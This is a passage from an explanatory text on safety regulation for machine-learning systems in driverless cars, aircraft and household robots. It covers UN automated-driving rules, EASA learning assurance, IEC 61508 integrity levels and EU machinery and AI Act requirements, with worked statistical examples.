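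An earlier version of the guidance described a requirement as ensuring "effective communication channels" within and outside the company. A proposed revision refers only to the existence of such channels, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The same proposal removes the expectation that the company actively develops its staff's competence, and focuses instead on whether it has and maintains training plans. This makes audits more consistent but moves them closer to the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave criticised.

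The manufacturer must then validate the driving system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. The test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limits. This directly addresses simulator validity, but the rules set no fixed limit on how far a simulation may differ from real driving.

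Authorities can use track tests to check the manufacturer's results, but such tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. If a car passes 30 of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in similar tests is still about 10%. Track tests are more useful for checking the simulator. If the simulator predicts that a car will stop 2 metres before a dummy, but on the track it stops only 20 centimetres before it, the authority has a reason to question all the simulated results.

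In the safety case, the manufacturer brings this evidence together and must argue that the system is free from *unreasonable risk* within its operating domain. The manufacturer must also explain how the car handles its own failures, for instance by using duplicate parts or switching off some functions.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle needs a protected recorder for data about automated driving. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical event, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

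Crashes are rare, so regulators also want to learn from near misses. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for comparing fleets, but most individual alarms would be false because normal driving is far more common than crashes. The data also come from human drivers, who make different mistakes than automated systems do.

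A safety case is harder to write for networks that handle the whole task, from camera image to steering. Japan has proposed that UNECE's experts examine these *end-to-end* systems in the next phase of their work, because investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause. In the taxi example, the developer could tell late detection apart from weak braking. With an end-to-end network there may be no separate detection result to test, so the developer has to rely more on tests of the whole car or on a guard with its own sensors.

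### No failure rate and no required proof

Neither UN rule contains a maximum failure rate. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Neither text requires a formal guarantee, so a manufacturer can include a proof in its safety case but can win approval without one.

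The European Union came closer to setting a numerical target in its rules for fully automated vehicles. In an annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission suggested one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but allowed manufacturers to justify a different measure. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate from driving data alone. At 25 miles per hour, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A company can't drive that far before release, so even with a numerical target it has to rely on simulation and argument.

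Without a numerical limit, it is harder for an authority to justify refusing approval. Under No. 185, an authority grants approval only if the vehicle type meets the requirements, and it can first evaluate the evidence and demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. It could refuse because the company's safety management fails the audit, the simulation isn't credible, or the safety case doesn't support its conclusion. Each of these refusals depends on expert judgement, since the authority can't point to a limit that the car exceeded, and a manufacturer with more engineers than the authority will be in a good position to contest it.

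That judgement matters more because countries recognise each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities would also apply to countries that receive approvals, and Britain replied that they would apply only to countries that grant them. A country may therefore have to accept a car based on an assessment that its own officials could not have made. Authorities inform one another of refusals, but a manufacturer can still apply first to the authority it expects to be easiest to convince.

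### Evidence before release in China, Britain and the United States

The UN rules leave much to national law, and governments differ most on who must be convinced that driverless cars are safe before they can carry passengers.

| Place | Who decides before release | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| China | The government, for each vehicle type | A mandatory national standard with specific driving requirements |
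| Britain | An approval authority, then the transport secretary | Type approval, then evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally |
| United States, federal rules | The manufacturer | Its own certification that the car meets general vehicle standards |
| California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | A permit application with the manufacturer's certifications and test information |

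China published its standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told UNECE that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. This suggests Chinese manufacturers will need similar evidence about their safety management and testing, and will also have to meet some requirements that an inspector can check more directly.

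The rules for emergencies, for example, require the car to be able to change lanes if the human who is supposed to take over does not respond. The car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but it may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must also turn on its hazard lights, as GlobalAutoRegs describes. A track test can show whether a car does all this when a tester triggers the manoeuvre, but it provides much less evidence about whether the car will recognise every situation that requires it.

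Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to decide, after type approval, whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally", with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft statement with ten principles, including that cars should obey traffic law, respond to hazards in good time, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. The government will give details of the authorisation process in a later consultation and has not yet specified exactly what documents or tests a company must provide.

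The Act requires the principles to aim for safety at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The draft sets the minimum at that level, which is higher than the average driver meets. In an earlier consultation on the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. Trials in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Human crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures are also available only after the car is in service, too late to inform the decision to release it. Kalra and Paddock found much the same difficulties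 for American roads.

Instead, the department wants to assess behaviour, partly by adapting the method driving examiners use. It expects that if cars behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe. That doesn't follow for a learned system. An examiner can pass a teenager after about 40 minutes because people who handle ordinary streets well rarely have a strange gap, such as not recognising a stopped bus. A neural network may have such a gap. A behavioural test is a reasonable minimum, but it covers only a sample of situations.

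Under another principle, a company that compares its cars with human drivers should use human data that comes from comparable places and sufficiently represents British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This could be hard for companies that rely on crash statistics to satisfy because, as Waymo has pointed out, nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A company will therefore probably need a model driver or a list of behaviours instead, and these are easier to adjust in its favour than a count of crashes.

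Under the draft, cars should also not cause a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A car that protected its passengers well but hit more cyclists could therefore fall short even if total injuries fell. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* likewise includes legal and ethical questions in the decision about whether a vehicle is safe enough. The transport secretary must report each year on how the whole fleet performs, which should help to reveal shifts in risk between groups.

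American federal law requires the least evidence in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which yet covers how well the software drives. A company can therefore release a driverless car that has ordinary controls without giving NHTSA a safety case. The agency can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, as happened with the taxis that passed school buses. Federal standards must also be specific and objective, which makes it hard to turn the UN's flexible approach into American law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text.

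Still, NHTSA is moving some way towards the same approach. On 31 July 2026, it opened a year-long comment period on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand the agency's authority over driverless vehicles and replace state rules with a clearer federal framework.

For now, states decide whether to allow driverless cars, and California is among the more demanding. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it can offer driverless cars for public use. The company must describe the car's operating domain, certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain, and certify that it has concluded from its own tests that the car is safe. The department can also take permits away. In October 2023, it suspended the taxi company Cruise's permits after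 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

In 2025, the department proposed revised rules that include a safety case and a minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars at each stage of the permit process. If a car drives those miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is about 6,000 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the RAND report had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car could therefore complete the required mileage without a crash and still be far more dangerous than a human driver, so the department would have to use the safety case to determine whether it is.

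## What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Aircraft makers need an authority's approval before they can sell a new design, whereas American carmakers can certify their own driverless cars. The approval rules set numerical limits, including a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a pump or generator from the measured rates of its parts. They can't show that software meets such a low limit because, as Butler and Finelli showed, the tests would take too long. Regulators therefore control how developers write and check software instead of asking for its failure rate.

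### Software levels and code coverage

The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first establish the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must cover |
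|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within a decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

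Developers trace requirements to code and base their tests on the requirements. They then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no reason to be there.

Suppose a landing aid warns the pilot when the aircraft is below 200 feet and the runway is not in view. One test with both conditions true triggers the warning, which is enough for level C. Level B requires a second test in which the warning stays off. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. These show that each condition can change the result by itself.

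None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply one. The standard rests on the inference that careful development leaves few dangerous faults, which Littlewood and Strigini considered weak. The safety record of airliners gives the inference some support, but that record comes from software whose rules were written by people, not learned from data.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs if the proof method is sound. Because a proof doesn't run the code, developers can't measure coverage in the usual way, so they must show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended code. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer.

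### Full coverage from one photograph

A neural network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. One photograph of a runway can execute every statement, and a handful can cover the program's few decisions. A network with random weights would achieve the same coverage because it runs the same program. Structural coverage is meant to reveal unintended behaviour, but in a network that behaviour comes from the weights.

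DO-333 doesn't solve this problem, because it needs a complete set of requirements. Engineers can write precise requirements for collision-avoidance networks, but not for how a runway looks to a camera.

In 2019, the American engineering society SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). It began by reviewing, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, whether existing standards suit machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes DO-178 and related standards as insufficient because AI developers start from data rather than requirements.

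### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes *learning assurance* for the parts of a system that learn from data. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as planned work to show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The network must meet its requirements, work on data not used in training, and withstand adverse conditions. The paper is guidance for applicants, not law.

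The process is W-shaped because it adds a second V to the usual one. In the first V, developers turn the requirements into data requirements, collect the data, train the network and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained network into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify it again. If they change the network after seeing the test results, they may need a new test set, since the old one is no longer independent.

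Alongside the software levels, EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1, the AI informs or advises a person who makes the decision. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person supervises and can override it. For example, Boeing's experimental taxiing system takes spoken instructions from ground control, plans a route and steers the aircraft while the pilots watch. At Level 3, the AI has full authority. A low AI level does not guarantee a low software level, because even a Level 1 system can be dangerous if it misleads a pilot at a critical moment.

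The concept paper contains a long list of numbered objectives, each usually followed by the kind of evidence that EASA expects to accept. Five of them show how it replaces requirements and code coverage:

| Objective | Wording | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Data requirements must include "the completeness and representativeness of the data sets" | Requirements for each type of data, which developers later check against the data |
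| LM-04 | "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." | A limit on how much worse the network performs in service than in development |
| LM-13 | The applicant must verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Tests with snow or fog, unfamiliar inputs and inputs chosen to mislead the network |
| LM-14 | The applicant must check the "anticipated generalisation bounds" against the test data | A record that the bound holds on the test data |
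| IMP-06 | Converting the network "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |

### A camera that finds runways

EASA illustrates the objectives with a landing aid by the Swiss company Daedalean. A neural network finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose and locates the runway's four corners. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and shows the pilot any deviation from the correct approach path. The system is for small aircraft landing on hard runways by day in clear weather. It is a Level 1 system because it only gives the pilot information.

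The developer has to show that its images cover these conditions. EASA lists eight main parameters for the example: altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. It suggests dividing each parameter into ranges and counting the images in each combination. With five ranges per parameter there are 390,625 combinations, so even a large collection will have no images for many of them.

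To verify performance, EASA suggests covering all pairs of parameters. Each of the 28 pairs has 25 combinations of values, or 700 in total, and a few dozen well-chosen images can include them all. Such a test set would reveal a failure that occurs when a low sun coincides with a short distance. It could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, as with the delivery robot that crossed on red.

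Representative data must also contain each condition about as often as it will occur in service. Statistical tests can check this for altitude or time of day, but EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background in an image. For images, EASA suggests using a program that estimates whether a set of them comes from the expected conditions. Representativeness can conflict with completeness, because adding many images of a rare condition makes the data more complete but less representative, unless the developer weights the images to correct for this, as in importance sampling.

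Objective LM-04 asks how far the network's results on these images apply to new ones. Its *generalisation gap* is the difference between its error rate on the training images and its error rate in service. EASA quotes a formula from statistical learning theory under which, with probability 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training images, and d measures how flexible this type of network is. Specifically, d is the largest number of inputs that such networks could label yes or no in every possible combination. For deep networks, d is usually at least about as large as the number of weights.

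Suppose d is 1 million, which is modest for image recognition, and the developer has 10 million independent training images. With δ at 5%, the formula limits the gap to 55 percentage points. If the network misses the runway in 1% of training images, the developer can guarantee only that it will miss the runway in fewer than 56% of images in service. Lowering that limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images, or 157 years of video at 25 images a second. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose without "an unreasonable amount of training data".

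The developer can instead measure the error rate on a separate test set, and the number of images needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. If the test images are independent, the chance that the measured error rate is more than ε below the true rate is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of images. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, n is about 15,000.

A camera taking 25 images a second records 15,000 in ten one-minute approaches, but successive images are almost identical, so the developer has closer to ten independent tests than 15,000. Daedalean therefore separated its data by runway and landing, and had an independent group create the test set. The selection of runways still limits how far the result generalizes.

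A margin of one percentage point is also far too wide for most aviation purposes. On large aircraft, a major failure, associated with level C, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. If a flight hour includes one approach and every missed runway causes such a failure, then by the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 300,000 independent approaches without a miss.

The complete system can tolerate more errors than this, because conventional software smooths the position over successive images. It also switches off its guidance when an image looks unfamiliar or the network's uncertainty is too high, and the pilot can usually see the runway. EASA sets no maximum value for the generalisation bound. It expects the developer to use the measured performance in the safety assessment of the whole system, and that assessment determines how good the network has to be.

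### Where proofs count as evidence

EASA calls formal methods promising for the robustness objective, LM-13, but says that current research limits them to "local evaluations". Like the robustness proofs for image classifiers, a local proof would not cover a different runway or a shadow across the tarmac.

EASA therefore suggests using the tools to search for failures. An optimisation program looks for a slightly altered image that misleads the network, and the developer adds that image to the training data. This may improve the network, but it does not prove anything about other images. In the runway example, the evidence of robustness consisted of maps showing which parts of an image influenced the network and an analysis of how the network's errors would affect the calculated position.

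Under EASA's objective IMP-06, the developer has to show that the network keeps its required properties after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer, which may use a different number format. EASA expects that this will need specific methods, such as formal methods. The task is easier to specify than runway recognition because the original network defines the right answer. The developer could try to prove that the two versions' outputs never differ by more than a stated tolerance. But if the original network misses a runway, the converted one will probably miss it too.

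Developers may also use AI to produce the proofs. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) says that a tool might not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, developers might need approval only for the program that checks the proofs.

### Rules in draft and a late standard

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The consultation closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to the comments in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas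 of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It adds Level 3, where a person may be absent or supervise from a distance, and covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Representative data is harder to define for reinforcement learning because the system's own actions determine which situations it encounters. If the system learns in a simulator, the developer must also show that the simulator is realistic.

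*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the opening chapters, describes a proposal to give credit for a *net safety benefit*. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails, but not how many accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for a software level one step lower, unless its failure could have the most catastrophic effects. This makes sense for a warning system in a light aircraft that would otherwise have none. But the developer has to show the benefit before the system has been used much. EASA would let the developer run the system alongside normal operations without anyone acting on its output, which would show what the AI would have advised but not how pilots would have responded.

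The same post describes an independent system that could take over the human's supervisory role at Level 3. This system resembles a guard, but supervising an aircraft as well as an attentive pilot does could be much harder than checking a height limit. It would also need its own assurance.

The joint committee's standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to turn such objectives into an accepted industrial process. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comment on a draft in August 2025, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. EUROCAE aims to publish a separate report in June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, so EASA's concept paper already covers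 techniques that the standard's first edition may not handle.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap contains principles and planned work, but no numbered objectives like EASA's. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses, learn from experience and rely on industry standards where it can. It also tells developers and regulators to treat AI as a tool, so that responsibility stays with people.

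The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. An authority can assess a fixed version much like any other software release, but a system that keeps changing may no longer be the one it approved. EASA's 2024 paper is stricter and rules out systems that learn in service. This would exclude one of the examples in the guard standard ASTM F3269, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight.

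American applicants have more freedom than European ones to propose their own evidence, but they know less in advance about what the FAA will accept. A guard built to F3269 could be part of that evidence. The FAA and EASA already recognise DO-178C, so if they also recognise ED-324/ARP6983, a manufacturer could use much of the same evidence for both.

### Level C as the current ceiling

Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at software level C or below, and networks trained without labels only at level D or below. These limits exclude any network whose failure could directly cause a crash. EASA says it set them because it has little operational experience with the guidance and can't yet say what evidence would be enough to meet some demanding objectives at the highest levels.

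With conventional equipment, engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower level than the function it supports, for instance when another part would catch its errors. For now, EASA doesn't allow such reductions for parts inside a machine-learning component. Even the runway camera may be close to the limit, since EASA's example assumes it could contribute to hazardous failures. On an airliner, failures that severe would normally require level B, although rules for light aircraft often accept a lower level.

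These limits describe what an applicant may propose, and a proposal at level C still needs approval. According to EASA's 2023 roadmap, the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. But in February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

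One group of researchers objects mainly that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. They developed a procedure for defining a network's operating conditions and tried it on a collision-avoidance system. The procedure addresses seven of the objectives, but they say it isn't enough for a complete assurance case.

Developers also lack guidance on hardware. Neural networks often run on graphics chips, where many calculations compete for memory and their timing can vary. EASA says its existing hardware guidance doesn't account for this. The flight tests of the runway camera used ordinary graphics chips not certified for aircraft, so a production version would need different hardware or new guidance. The developer would also have to verify the network again on the computer installed in the aircraft.

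## Rules for machinery and household robots

The maker of a robot mower usually checks the design itself, whereas an aviation authority examines each new aircraft design before anyone may sell it. In the European Union, the mower's maker assesses the risks, compiles the technical documents, signs a declaration that the mower meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE mark. The law requires an outside assessment only for listed categories of machine, even though the people around a mower have no training and may include toddlers.

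The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will set the main rules from 20 January 2027. It replaces a directive from 2006.

### Toes, cats and flower beds

The regulation aims to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property. But its safety requirements define both hazard and risk in terms of "injury or damage to health". The maker therefore has to assess the risk of the mower cutting someone's toe, but not of it damaging a flower bed. The wording leaves it unclear whether injuries to animals count.

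An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Some machines need both. National authorities can order a maker to correct or recall a machine that endangers pets or property, even if the machine meets every requirement.

| Duty under the Machinery Regulation | People | Pets | Furniture and buildings |
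|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk before sale | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Detect them, if the machine works in an open area | Yes | Yes | Only if hitting them could endanger people, pets or the machine's safe operation |
| Correct or recall a dangerous machine | Yes | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |

A hedgehog is not a domestic animal, so a robot mower only has to detect it as an obstacle. The rules give buildings some indirect protection, because a machine must not catch fire, and a fire that endangers people usually damages the house too.

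### Safety functions and integrity levels

Engineers use IEC 61508, the general standard for *functional safety*, to show that a machine's electronics are reliable enough. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system acting correctly when needed. It includes a switch that stops a mower's blade, but not a fixed metal shield around the blade. One *safety function* is to stop the blade when someone lifts the mower, before a hand can reach it.

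Engineers work out how much each safety function has to reduce the risk and give it a *safety integrity level* from 1 to 4:

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
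| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

IEC 61508 counts damage to property as harm, so engineers can also assign a level to a function that protects only a building. Machine makers mostly use two related standards. IEC 62061 uses the same levels, but only up to 3. ISO 13849 uses "performance levels" from a to e, where d covers the same range of dangerous failure rates per hour as level 2.

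Engineers calculate these rates for hardware that fails at random. If a lift switch sticks dangerously once in 2 million hours, its failure rate falls within level 2. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 grades development techniques for each level instead of requiring a measured failure rate, much as DO-178C does for aircraft software.

Formal methods are among those techniques. The standard recommends them at levels 2 and 3, both for writing the specification and for verifying the program, and highly recommends them at level 4. A maker who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. Since IEC 62061 stops at level 3, the maker of a household robot can normally follow these standards without formally proving that the program meets its specification.

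The same tables advise against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above. The advice covers only this use and predates today's neural networks, but the standard gives no method for assigning a level to a trained network.

### A detector that misses a child without breaking

Suppose the mower stops its blade when a neural network detects a person in the camera image. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the camera and the chip in the usual way. But if the network misses a child in a green raincoat in front of a hedge, nothing has broken, and it will probably miss the same view again. IEC 61508 calls this a *systematic* failure. Its methods for preventing such failures rely on complete specifications and traceable code, which a learned detector doesn't have.

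The maker could try to measure the network's failure rate instead. By the rule of three, it would take 3 million hours without a failure to show that the rate is below one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for level 2. A thousand mowers that each run for 1,000 hours a year would need three years. But the lawn is empty for most of those hours, so most of them wouldn't test the detector.

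Counting encounters is more useful. If a child approaches the mower once every ten hours, the network can miss at most one approach in 100,000, and showing this takes 300,000 approaches without a miss. If a child approaches every hour, the limit is one in a million. Testing a moving blade with real children is too dangerous, so the maker has to use dummies, recorded images or simulation, and then show that these resemble real children.

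Many makers can avoid the problem by assigning the integrity level to parts other than the network, as in the guard design described earlier. In a robot mower, for example, a bump sensor and a lift switch stop the blade, and the network only steers the mower around people. This works when the blade sits well inside the casing, because touching the casing does little harm. It works less well for a home-help robot carrying a pan of boiling soup, because a bump sensor reacts only after the collision that spills the soup.

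### Sorting AI by its role in a safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, addresses this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts these uses into levels, which would apply to a mower roughly as follows:

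| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a mower |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety function | A network detects people and stops the blade |
| B | Helps to develop a safety function | A coding assistant writes the program for the lift switch |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans the route and determines how often the mower bumps into people |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate from it | A network identifies weeds for the owner's app |

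Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose the bump sensor fails once in 1,000 contacts and the mower touches people ten times a season. The mower then fails to stop about once in 100 seasons. If an update to the route planner raises contacts to 100 a season, the mower fails to stop about once in ten seasons, although nobody has changed the safety function.

The report also puts AI technologies into three classes. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not, but developers can identify other suitable methods. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small model that engineers can review completely might be in Class I, but a deep network that recognises people is in Class II at best.

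TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. The 2024 report gives makers a useful vocabulary, but no rule for converting a network's test results into an integrity level. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part keeps the same three uses of AI. ISO/IEC registered the project for the requirements part in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and a committee draft must pass through further stages before publication.

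### Outside assessment for "self-evolving" safety components

Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine, but not the rest of the machine. The maker can have the body examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or check each machine.

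A conventional device that detects people is in a less strict category. Its maker can do the assessment itself if the device follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. The maker of a machine on neither list always does its own assessment.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". In the ordinary sense, a network that stays fixed after training does not evolve, so under this narrow reading its maker could avoid the outside assessment. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues for a broader reading that may also include models trained before sale. Intertek is a testing company and could gain business from that reading. But a fixed network can fail to detect a child, as a changing one can, so the broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better.

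The European Commission's guide to the regulation should help settle the question, although it won't be binding. On 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the regulation applies, its editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still finalising the part on autonomous mobile machines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

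The regulation excludes household appliances that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover, so a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is not "machinery". A home-help robot that cleans might be an appliance too, but one that lifts people out of a chair is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that makers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, even if they don't follow a harmonised standard. The same learned detector could therefore need an outside assessment in a mower but not in a kitchen robot.

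### What the control system must do

The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". No person detector based on machine learning could meet this requirement if it were read literally. But the regulation allows for objectives that the state of the art may make unattainable, and the maker must then come as close to them as possible. It sets no maximum failure rate for such a detector, so the maker and any outside assessor have to judge whether the detector comes close enough.

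Requirements for machines that act autonomously are more specific. They must not change their own settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while they are learning. They must record data about their safety software's decisions, and the maker must keep these data for a year. They must stay within their defined task and "movement space".

A maker can turn the last requirement into a formal specification, such as "the blade never turns outside this boundary". Suppose the mower's measured position is accurate to within 0.2 metres and the mower travels at most 0.3 metres before the blade stops. It then satisfies the specification if it begins stopping the blade when its measured position is 0.5 metres inside the boundary. The proof doesn't require a definition of a child or a flower bed. But it no longer holds if a tree blocks the satellite signal and the measured position is wrong by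 a metre, and the specification does not protect a child who is already on the lawn.

### Testing against "probabilistic thresholds"

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a statistical bound. Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to test it before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For a home-help robot, the metric could be the share of crawling children that it fails to detect, and the threshold could be one in 1,000. The maker has to set the threshold before the test, so it can't choose one that the robot's results already meet.

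The Act doesn't specify the threshold or a confidence level. If the robot detects all 100 crawling dolls in a test, its measured miss rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 100. Showing that the rate is below a threshold of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. An assessor who looks only at the measured rate could accept a robot that misses 30 times as many children as that threshold allows.

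Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The maker must state the accuracy in the instructions, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates these requirements into seven checks, none of which is a formal proof. They include stress tests, deliberately introduced faults, attempts to mislead the system, and monitoring for changes in the data it receives.

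Two of the checks would provide little assurance for a home-help robot. One is whether a human can take over when the system fails, but the robot may be alone with someone who has dementia. The other is *calibration*, which means that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A network can be well calibrated on average and still make wrong predictions with high confidence about people lying on the floor, who may be the ones who most need help.

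### The changes of July 2026

These duties were due to apply to high-risk AI in machinery from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts, to 2 August 2028.

The AI Act's testing and accuracy duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those duties, and these must apply by the same date in 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from KAN, a German body for workplace safety standards, describes the change as long contentious and introduced at short notice.

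The change should spare makers from having the same detector assessed under two laws, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Makers can meanwhile use standards written for the AI Act, once the EU has accepted them. But for up to a year and a half after January 2027, a maker can sell a mower with a learned person detector without a specific legal duty to test the detector against probabilistic thresholds. The general safety requirements and any outside assessment still apply.

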